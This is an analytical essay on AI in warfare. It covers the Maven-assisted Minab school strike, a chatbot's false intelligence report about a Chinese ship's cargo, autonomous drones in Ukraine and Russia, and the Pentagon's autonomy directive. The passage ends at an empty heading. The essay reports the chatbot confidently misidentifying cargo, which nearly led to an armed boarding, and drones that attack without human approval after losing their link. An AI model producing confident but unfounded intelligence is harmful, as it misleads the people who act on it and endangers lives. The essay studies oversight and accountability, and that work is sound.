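On the first morning of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the attack to an American airstrike with two cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

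The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. But within two weeks, a preliminary military assessment found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official cited by Michigan Public (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

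There is also good evidence that the target data was out of date. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, found that military databases still listed the site as a Guards facility. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation, but its headline goes too far because the Pentagon has published no findings. By 2017, walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the base. A satellite picture from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

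An analyst noticed these changes in 2019, almost seven years before the strike, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. As a result, this reason to stop never reached anyone who could act on it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes the same missed note.

### What Maven did and didn't do

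The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. According to Bloomberg's sources, it took the mislabelled site from military records and included it among the places recommended for attack on the first day. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, but this doesn't establish that Claude was involved with the school.

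Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab. This resembles the automation bias that researchers have produced in experiments, except that the staff seem to have relied on Maven for a check that nobody had set it up to perform.

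Three of CNN's sources made a more serious allegation, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's account, but both could be right, because a system can warn that a file is old without detecting that it is wrong.

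If the allegation is true, the software flagged a reason to stop and people did not respond, so adding more alerts would do little good. The designers could instead have made the alert keep a site off the target list until someone had reviewed it again and approved it.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Palantir did not write the database entry, so its first claim is fair. After the strike, it added a feature to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target. Erfan takes this as a sign that Palantir had been responsible for closing the gap. A company can improve a product after an accident it did not cause, but the change suggests that such a check was technically possible.

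People who might have caught the mistake had also lost their jobs. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered deep cuts to the offices that work to reduce civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Erfan. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. The office that oversees the Pentagon's use of AI had only three of its ten posts filled in February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

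David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision to strike. Pentagon officials also stress that Maven does not select targets by itself and that commanders decide. They are probably right, but if a commander approved the site as a naval facility, that approval rested on outdated information, because the site was no longer one.

### The inquiries and the new software

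The military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, and its findings reached Central Command in April, according to the CNN report carried by KEYT. In that report, an official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and needed further study. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the November midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not set a release date, so the public could not check the leaked accounts against the evidence.

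The laws of war require all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take them. This argument is hard to answer because checking was clearly feasible. Commercial satellite images showed the playground, and an analyst had already spotted the change.

The bombing continued, and American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), or about 400 a day after the first day. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson objects that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause and commission an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Such a pause could have protected other sites with old entries in the same databases, but it would also have given Iran time to recover.

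The Yeshiva World, summarising Bloomberg, reports that the military and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Analysts also have more public information about civilian activity near a target and must follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

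These changes are sensible because they give the reviewer evidence from outside the database under review. However, Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a false entry could remain after someone has caught it and mislead the next person who uses the database without Maven's checks.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Its answer, which combined public information with secret intercepted signals, was that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military. CNN reported this on 18 September, and *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the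 story in full.

The report "immediately set off alarm bells", according to CNN's original article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation.

Accounts differ on who found the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst. But CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), reported that "officials dug deeper into the report put together by" the analyst. The Jerusalem Post seems to have misread that sentence. CNN does not identify the officials or explain why they looked again, and Keating also writes that it is unclear how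 they discovered the error. They may have been following a routine procedure, or someone may have happened to doubt the report.

This account comes from four anonymous sources, not all of whom confirmed every detail. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said military aircraft were in the air. The command and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. China might have answered a boarding with only a furious protest, but officials would have taken a serious risk for no reason.

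Anyone who knew the ship was Chinese could see the wider implications of boarding it. That alone did not stop the preparations, presumably because a nuclear cargo seemed to justify the risk. At Pristina in 1999, Jackson and Blunt had the main facts right and had to judge the consequences. The commanders who prepared to board the ship might have judged the consequences sensibly and still gone ahead, because they were wrong about the most important fact.

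The report's format made the mistake harder to notice. Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford University and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She said AI makes it "so much easier to be confident" while showing people less of the sources. A superior who read the analyst's report relied on it much as Admiral Less relied on what the Vincennes told him.

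CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. If so, this near miss is weak evidence that the checks work, since an error nobody caught might still look like a successful operation.

### Twenty seconds or half an hour

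Approval can be very fast. At 20 seconds each, the pace that the Israeli officer described, one person could clear 1,000 targets in

1,000 × 20 = 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

The same person could get through all 37,000 of Lavender's names in about five 40-hour weeks.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. The published accounts do not give the number of reviewers or the time they spent on each target. This table shows how much time they could have spent on each target if they had done all the checks for 1,000 targets in a single day.

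| Reviewers | Hours each works | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 43 seconds |
| 10 | 12 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 12 | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 24 | 29 minutes |
| 84 | 12 | 1 hour |

The first row of the table matches the size of Central Command's civilian-harm team after the cuts, and the second matches its size before them. The team's work was never simply to approve every target, but the figures give an idea of how little one person could have done. If two people had to check each target separately, all the times in the table would halve.

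The military did not have to do all this checking in a day. A Patriot crew has about a minute because a missile may be on its way, whereas the school had been visible from above for years. Twenty reviewers working 12-hour days for ten days would have had about two hours and 24 minutes per target. The order for a large assault came only in the last days of February, according to Erfan, so staff had less time than in earlier wars. Speed may be essential when the target is a leader at a meeting, but it is much less important for a fixed target such as a walled compound.

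More time would not necessarily have saved the school, because a reviewer who spent 29 minutes reading the database entry would still have seen a Revolutionary Guards facility. The check needed a source of information that did not repeat the original mistake, such as a recent satellite picture, in which a reviewer might have seen the football pitch within a minute.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong. Reviewers who see only the database might catch 5% of the errors however long they look, leaving 9 or 10 wrong targets on the list. With recent pictures and local information, they might catch 80%, leaving two. These percentages are invented, but adding a second source would reduce errors much more than extending the review from 20 seconds to half an hour.

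Reviewers also need to know which cases deserve a closer look. If software flagged the 200 entries that had gone longest without an update, 20 people working around the clock could spend more than two hours on each and give the rest a quick check. The analyst's report on the Chinese ship could have carried a similar warning, that its central claim came from a chatbot. Officials would then have known to examine the original intelligence before anyone sent up aircraft.

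Finally, a reviewer's doubt has to affect the decision. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, staff could skip a warning and continue. A reviewer who expects commanders to be annoyed by every delay may do the same. Under a safe default, the target would stay off the list until someone answered the warning, which would give anyone in a hurry a reason to answer it. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They are surely right if a reviewer can approve a target with one click but has to argue for refusing it.

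### The case for faster targeting

The military's main argument for using AI is speed. According to The Jerusalem Post, officials told CNN that AI helps commanders decide more quickly what to strike and where to move forces, and that the United States must not fall behind in case it has to fight China. Speed can save lives when a missile launcher is about to fire or move, and an army that takes hours over each decision may lose to one that takes minutes.

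AI could also reduce errors, and Minab is the best argument for this. No human reviewer can read every database, but software could compare them all and might have found the analyst's note from 2019. It could do this for 1,000 sites without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Maven's new features are meant to catch inconsistencies that people miss, and a military that banned such tools after Minab would lose a good way to identify another school before striking it.

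Evidence that these systems make fewer mistakes is much thinner. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and less than 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. AI has improved enormously since then, so those figures are a poor guide to Maven today. They also measure object recognition, while the mistake at Minab came from an old record of what the building was for, which better recognition of tanks and trucks would not have corrected. A useful test would count how many wrong targets reached commanders with and without the software, using the same intelligence.

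Deaths can rise even when there is a real improvement in accuracy, if the number of targets also rises. Suppose analysts working by hand produce 100 targets a day, of which 2% are wrong, and software lets them produce 1,000 a day, of which 1% are wrong. The error rate has halved, but the number of wrong targets has risen from 2 a day to 10.

Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is sceptical that the extra strikes save lives overall by ending the war sooner, as a commander might argue. He told O'Connor that these systems are used mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran within a month, but Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the war began.

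## Drones in Ukraine that attack without a radio link

In Gaza and Iran, people approved the strikes and could have asked a superior about any target first. Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose that option partway through an attack because a jammer blocks the radio link to the drone, which then can't send a query or receive a reply.

Both armies have responded by putting AI on their drones. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex recalls hitting what looked like a Russian tank 20 km away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said.

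By 2024, jamming had already badly reduced hit rates. A Ukrainian official quoted in The Christian Science Monitor said that most units flying small camera-guided drones hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs an average of about 6.7 drones per hit without autonomous navigation (1 ÷ 0.15) and 1.3 with it (1 ÷ 0.75). Fewer misses could also spare bystanders, since a drone that misses may explode somewhere else. But the Ukrainian forces in the CSIS report expected these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", so a successful strike could still damage a neighbouring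 house.

### Who picks the target

With terminal guidance, a pilot picks out a target through the drone's camera and locks on, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, puts this last phase at several hundred metres. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 500 metres in 25 seconds. Until the pilot locks on, he can still telephone a commander, even if the commander cannot reach the drone. If the radio link fails after lock-on, nobody can call off the attack.

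For a drone that searches an area, people set where it goes and what kinds of object it attacks, and the drone's software selects the specific target. The software must identify what an object is, which is harder than following a vehicle that a pilot has selected, because following only requires matching one camera image to the next. The operator can ask a superior for confirmation only before launch, when nobody yet knows which vehicle or person the drone will attack.

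Some systems fall between terminal guidance and autonomous weapons. According to Ukraine's defence ministry, operators fly some long-range drones to a designated "target grid", where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system*, 2026). This is terminal guidance over a longer distance if a person has already chosen a specific target in the grid, such as one fuel tank, but the drone is an autonomous weapon if its software makes that choice. A single model may also do both jobs. The Bumblebee drone can pick out a particular target at a base and finish the attack with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026).

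### The test near Bakhmut

In 2024 Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut in what their makers called "Terminator Mode", with no radio link and no video sent back. This became public on 10 June 2026, when *New Scientist* published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026). Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

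By this account, the drones selected whom to kill after people chose the area and the moment of launch. Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for the deaths, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. He sells drones, so he has a reason to make them sound deadly. But this was awkward to admit, because the defence ministry's rules require a person to verify targets. The test probably happened, but without video nobody can check what the drones identified, or whether one of the soldiers was wounded or trying to surrender.

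The result was also modest, given that the ten drones were supposed to kill everything in the area. One academic told *New Scientist* that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. That is a guess, since the result would have been the same if the area had been nearly empty. Ukraine has not given up on the idea. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that its forces were testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea.

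### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), found that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it was supposed to find a final target by itself, probably propane tanks. It failed to clear a nearby building and blew up, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

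This attack is much better documented than the one near Bakhmut. The roughly six drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. One was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images the drone used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of target it would attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own.

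However, all the investigators were Ukrainian, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from two other drones that had failed to explode. There is strong evidence that Russia attacked the city with drones that choose their own targets, and somewhat weaker evidence about the last seconds of the drone that killed three people.

The software did not choose those three people as targets either. Men had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the drone then flew badly. A pilot with a working link might have steered round the building, but he would presumably have aimed for the same tanks. Asking a superior would have helped only if the superior had objected to the target, and nothing suggests that a Russian commander did.

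### The case for not asking

A rule that a drone must have a link before it attacks would let the enemy prevent attacks by jamming the link, and let whoever supplies the link prevent them by cutting it off. In November 2026, new restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian attack drones. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that after three days, every mission that depended on the service had reportedly failed.

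Soldiers can also die while an operator tries to restore the link. If the drone has found the gun that is shelling a trench, each minute of delay gives the gun crew time to fire again or drive away. The deadline is rarely as strict as in missile defence, though. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He also thinks a human in the loop is largely an illusion, because operators come under pressure to defer to the AI.

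Finally, a commander may make the most important decision before launch. Suppose she sends a drone to a stretch of road behind enemy lines that civilians left months ago, allows it to attack only armoured vehicles, and has it shut down after half an hour. She has already considered who might be there and what the drone might hit. A superior could confirm the plan before launch, and asking again about each vehicle might add very little.

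The argument from jamming is strong, but it mostly supports terminal guidance. CSIS's figures are for autonomous navigation, which doesn't require a drone to choose its own target. Hoskins's point about deference is also weaker for terminal guidance, because a pilot who picks the target himself has no machine's choice to defer to. For a bridge or a depot, a person can choose the target from a satellite picture and ask a superior days in advance. Letting the drone choose helps most against moving targets beyond the reach of any link, such as the tanks on the commander's road. That is a real military advantage, but a much smaller one than "jamming makes autonomy necessary" implies.

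### Corn's argument

The American law professor Geoffrey Corn gives the best legal defence of approval in advance. In *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016), he points out that soldiers are autonomous too. No commander can be certain what they will do, but they are allowed to fight because training and command give enough confidence that they will obey the law. He would hold a machine to the same standard or a higher one.

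Corn compares the landmine with the Phalanx gun on warships. Neither can tell a soldier from a civilian, but many states ban the mine and hardly anyone objects to the gun. He argues that this is because almost nothing except a missile flies fast and low at a warship, whereas anyone may step on a mine. A well-chosen setting can therefore make up for a weapon's lack of judgement, and the commander on the empty road is relying on this.

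But Corn places the main responsibility earlier, with the people who develop and buy the weapon and the lawyers who advise them. They must provide the decisive check by defining what the weapon is for, how it should work and where it may be used. A commander trains her soldiers and sets an example for them, but she can't do either for a machine. She will "merely unleash" it, taking its abilities on faith. She is still guilty if she deliberately uses it to break the law. Her liability for an unintended crime is harder to establish, because it normally assumes that she could have influenced whoever committed it.

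Corn is right that a field commander can't inspect the software, but his own example, Phalanx, shows that she has more responsibility than he gives her. Phalanx is safe because of where and when crews switch it on, and someone has to make that choice on the day. Testers can certify a drone for use on roads without civilians, but they can't know whether a family drove down a particular road an hour before an attack. Both checks are necessary, because the certificate gives no assurance unless the commander checks that the road is free of civilians.

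The attack on Zaporizhzhia seems to have had neither check. Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing such drones there since May. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", while international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. He thinks courts are unlikely to convict a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while out of contact. He may be too pessimistic about this case, since civilian deaths are easy to foresee when sending explosives to a petrol station in a city. His point is stronger for a commander who sends a drone to an empty road, where it happens to kill a civilian.

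### What changes after launch

Approval in advance covers only the changes that somebody foresaw. If civilians enter an area at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that some have entered by *t* hours after a person last looked is 1 − e^(−*t*/10).

| Time since a person last looked | Chance that civilians have arrived |
|---|---|
| 25 seconds (the end of a terminally guided attack) | 0.07% |
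| 17 minutes (a 20 km flight at 20 metres per second) | 3% |
| 2 hours | 18% |
| 6 hours | 45% |

The rate is invented, but the table shows why a time limit matters and why treaty proposals would restrict how long such weapons may operate. It also shows why terminal guidance, which runs only briefly, is a much smaller departure from human control. Armies have long fired shells that nobody can recall, and a shell is rarely in the air for much more than a minute.

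A drone might detect the civilians if its makers had trained it to look for them. A ceasefire is harder to detect, because a camera image can't show that two governments have signed an agreement. A commander who knows in advance when the ceasefire will start can set the drone to shut down before then, but if it comes unexpectedly, a drone without a link will continue its mission until it reaches its time limit or runs out of fuel.

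### When the link drops

Someone has to decide before launch what the drone will do if it loses contact. The Kyiv Post quotes Ukrainian maker TAF Drones advertising a module that continues the attack "Alone. Without you." Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, describes two worse programs for lost contact in Russian drones over Kyiv. The standard one keeps searching for a target until the fuel runs out, and the other strikes anywhere, according to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report.

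On 2 December 2026 a Russian drone hit a car park beside Kyiv's opera house and damaged the German embassy opposite. Germany summoned the Russian ambassador. Kryzhanivska reports that Russia used drones with autonomous guidance against the city that day, but it isn't clear whether this drone had one of the programs Beskrestnov describes or whether anyone had jammed it. A drone that strikes wherever it happens to be could easily damage an embassy without anyone having chosen to attack it.

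Safer defaults exist, but all of them have drawbacks. The reach figures below are for an imaginary drone with enough fuel for 100 km and a speed of 100 km/h.

| Response to a lost link | Reach | Military cost | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | 50 km | Halves the reach; the enemy may follow the drone to its crew | It may land with live explosives |
| Loiter for 10 minutes, hoping to reconnect | 83 km | The target may leave; air defences get longer to shoot | It still needs a rule for when time runs out |
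| Self-destruct | 100 km | A jammer destroys a drone every time it works | Debris or an explosion below |
| Continue the attack | 100 km | None from jamming | Nobody can stop a mistake |

Returning makes most sense for an expensive drone with fuel to spare. It also has to find its way home while the enemy jams satellite navigation, which Ukraine's long-range drones can already do by comparing the ground below with stored satellite pictures. A cheap quadcopter that uses most of its battery to reach the front can't return, so it can only loiter briefly or destroy itself. Self-destruction over a city could kill the people it was meant to spare. A designer could instead have the drone fly to an empty field that its crew picked before launch, if it has enough fuel.

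A sensible rule would let a drone finish its attack after losing its link only if a person had already chosen the target, since the drone would then be carrying out a decision that person made seconds earlier with the target in view. Otherwise, the drone should loiter for a while and then return or destroy itself. Something like this already seems possible. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes footage in which a drone lost its signal several times, displayed a message that it was awaiting confirmation of a target, and only then locked on.

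This rule would preserve most of the benefits terminal guidance has given Ukraine's pilots. It would forbid attacks like the one near Bakhmut, so an army would lose some chances to hit tanks and guns that no pilot can see. An exception for places as empty as the open sea might be reasonable, but a commander would need recent evidence that the place was still empty.

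## What current rules demand: the Pentagon directive and the United Nations talks

American policy doesn't forbid a drone from picking its own target after losing its radio link, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's detailed policy on these weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Governments have discussed international rules at the United Nations since 2014, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write some.

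### Judgement without approval

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Judgement here means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which does not require manual control. A commander who checks that a road is empty and sends a drone there for half an hour has exercised judgement in this sense, even if nobody approves the attack that follows.

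The Pentagon directive does not require a person to approve every attack, though officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. It explains how to get an autonomous weapon approved, which would be pointless if a person had to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive prohibits no particular weapon system. In June 2026 an unnamed defence official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official may have meant the "wider loop" that includes the decision to launch.

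The flexibility is reasonable because a Phalanx crew facing a missile can't work to the same standard as a staff planning a strike on a bunker. But it also makes violations hard to prove, because the rule's key word can mean something different for each weapon.

### What counts as choosing the target

The US Department of Defense sorts weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself. The directive calls an autonomous weapon operator-supervised if an operator can step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage, but still classes it as autonomous.

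Whether a drone counts as autonomous depends largely on how a target group is defined. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A pilot in Ukraine who locks on to one vehicle is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while a drone with orders to attack any tank it finds would be autonomous. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia carried a list of target types, so it would have been autonomous under American rules.

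The boundary is less clear for missiles that find their target after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. The missile can still find something else, as in 2003, when a Patriot interceptor sent after a false missile track found an American jet.

The category helps determine whether a weapon needs special approval from senior officials. These examples apply the directive's wording to the kinds of weapons described in earlier cases, plus a jammer.

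| Weapon and use | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a tank its pilot has locked on to | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx gun defending a crewed warship against missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Turret guarding a base against people, with an optional password gate | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone without a link that searches an area for any tank | Autonomous | Yes |
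| Jammer that picks out enemy radars by itself | Autonomous | No |

The turret needs review even if its owner always uses the password, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no autonomous mode. This is sensible, since the next owner might switch off the password requirement.

The exemption for supervised defensive weapons covers firing at equipment, but not at people, when there is little time or too many missiles for a crew to handle one by one. The case for automatic fire is strongest in this setting, but it is also where Patriot missiles killed three friendly airmen. The exemption also covers weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, where the case is weaker because the army might lose only a machine if fire is delayed. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements on human judgement, testing and legal review.

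The directive excludes some systems, including mines, cyber weapons and anything that isn't a weapon system. Software such as Maven, which recommended the school in Minab as a target, probably belongs in that last group because it carries no explosives. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would extend the directive to software like Maven, but it would also bring a great deal of ordinary intelligence software under rules meant for guns and missiles.

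### Three officials, asked twice

If a weapon needs senior review, three officials must approve it before formal development and three must approve it before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the one before fielding.

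At the first review, officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement, keeps attacks within limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers must also have made a preliminary review. At the second, officials look for evidence from realistic tests, adequate training for operators and a way to reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended. They also verify that someone will watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail. This monitoring is the directive's main safeguard against distribution shift, but it depends on people noticing the change in time, and an enemy may cause one suddenly, for example with a new jammer.

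An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected opposition change substantially. A drone approved for open desert would presumably need fresh approval for a city, although someone has to decide what counts as a substantial change.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review. The waiver removes the two rounds of approval but not the requirement to allow human judgement. A law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, and an earlier law requires a yearly report on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service.

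The public can't judge how demanding the reviews are or tell how many weapons, if any, officials have rejected. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department still "largely unforthcoming".

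The review is a form of advance approval, much as Corn recommends. Very senior people decide with time to think, but they judge a type of weapon, perhaps years before a commander aims one at a particular road.

### The clause that requires a machine to stop or ask

One clause of the Pentagon directive comes close to requiring a weapon to seek confirmation. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete their attacks within the timeframe, area and other limits the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

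The clause has a safe default, because a weapon that can't reach its operator must stop. But the clause takes effect only when the weapon can't stay within its limits, and in practice the weapon has to detect that by itself, which is much easier for some limits than for others.

| Commander's limit | What the weapon must detect | How it could miss a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 30 minutes | Elapsed time | A faulty clock, which is rare |
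| Stay inside a marked area | Its own position | The enemy jams or fakes satellite navigation |
| Attack only tanks | What kind of object it sees | It confidently mistakes a tractor for a tank |
| Hold fire if civilians are near | People, including those indoors | It cannot see through a roof |
| Do not draw in another country | Whose troops these are and how their government would react | Its sensors don't measure this |

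Even the second limit can cause problems. Suppose a drone without satellite navigation estimates its position with an error of up to 2% of the distance flown. After 20 km, it could be 400 metres from its estimated position. If the edge of its permitted area lies 300 metres from a village, the drone could attack in the village while its own records show no breach. A designer can allow for this by having the drone stop well short of the boundary, but only if they know how large the error might be.

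The clause makes its largest assumptions in the last three rows. A weapon has to detect its own mistakes or account for things its sensors cannot detect, and calibration tends to fail under unfamiliar conditions. The Patriot computer that classified the Tornado as a missile had no indication of an error, so a clause like this would not have led it to request human input.

Losing the radio link doesn't trigger the clause either, because a drone with no antenna can still finish an attack within its assigned area and time limit. The "Terminator Mode" test near Bakhmut could have complied with the directive if the three officials had approved it.

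The clause also assumes that the commander's intentions are correct. At Minab, the missiles appear to have hit the building the Americans meant to hit, but the Americans were mistaken about what it was. The directive defines an unintended engagement mainly as force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't mean to target, so the clause doesn't address a weapon that accurately carries out a mistaken decision.

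Finally, the weapon's request goes to its operator, whom the directive defines as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. That person could be a sergeant, and the clause does not require the sergeant to refer the request to a superior, even when the attack could start a war.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The directive had no fixed review cycle before. The memorandum is meant to speed up the military's use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

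That is a standard for supervision and doesn't require permission before an attack. The memorandum criticizes rivals for using military AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", but it never mentions human judgement. It says AI systems should "respect the chain of command", which the people revising the directive could use to support a rule on seeking confirmation.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The law requires it to tell Congress's defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, but the public may not hear of it, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex. The 2023 text is therefore the best guide to American policy, though parts of it may already be out of date.

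Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, thought 90 days was too short. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how a revised directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He also warned that an enemy might trigger accidents with hastily fielded systems, because an accident could lead another country to withdraw permission for American bases or flights. A weapon's operator could easily overlook such wider consequences.

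Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the revision because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. No commander wants a drone that attacks its own side, but a drone that attacks tanks very reliably may still be unable to detect when its commander should ask someone first. Horowitz would like Congress to write into law that people are central to decisions on the use of force.

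### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

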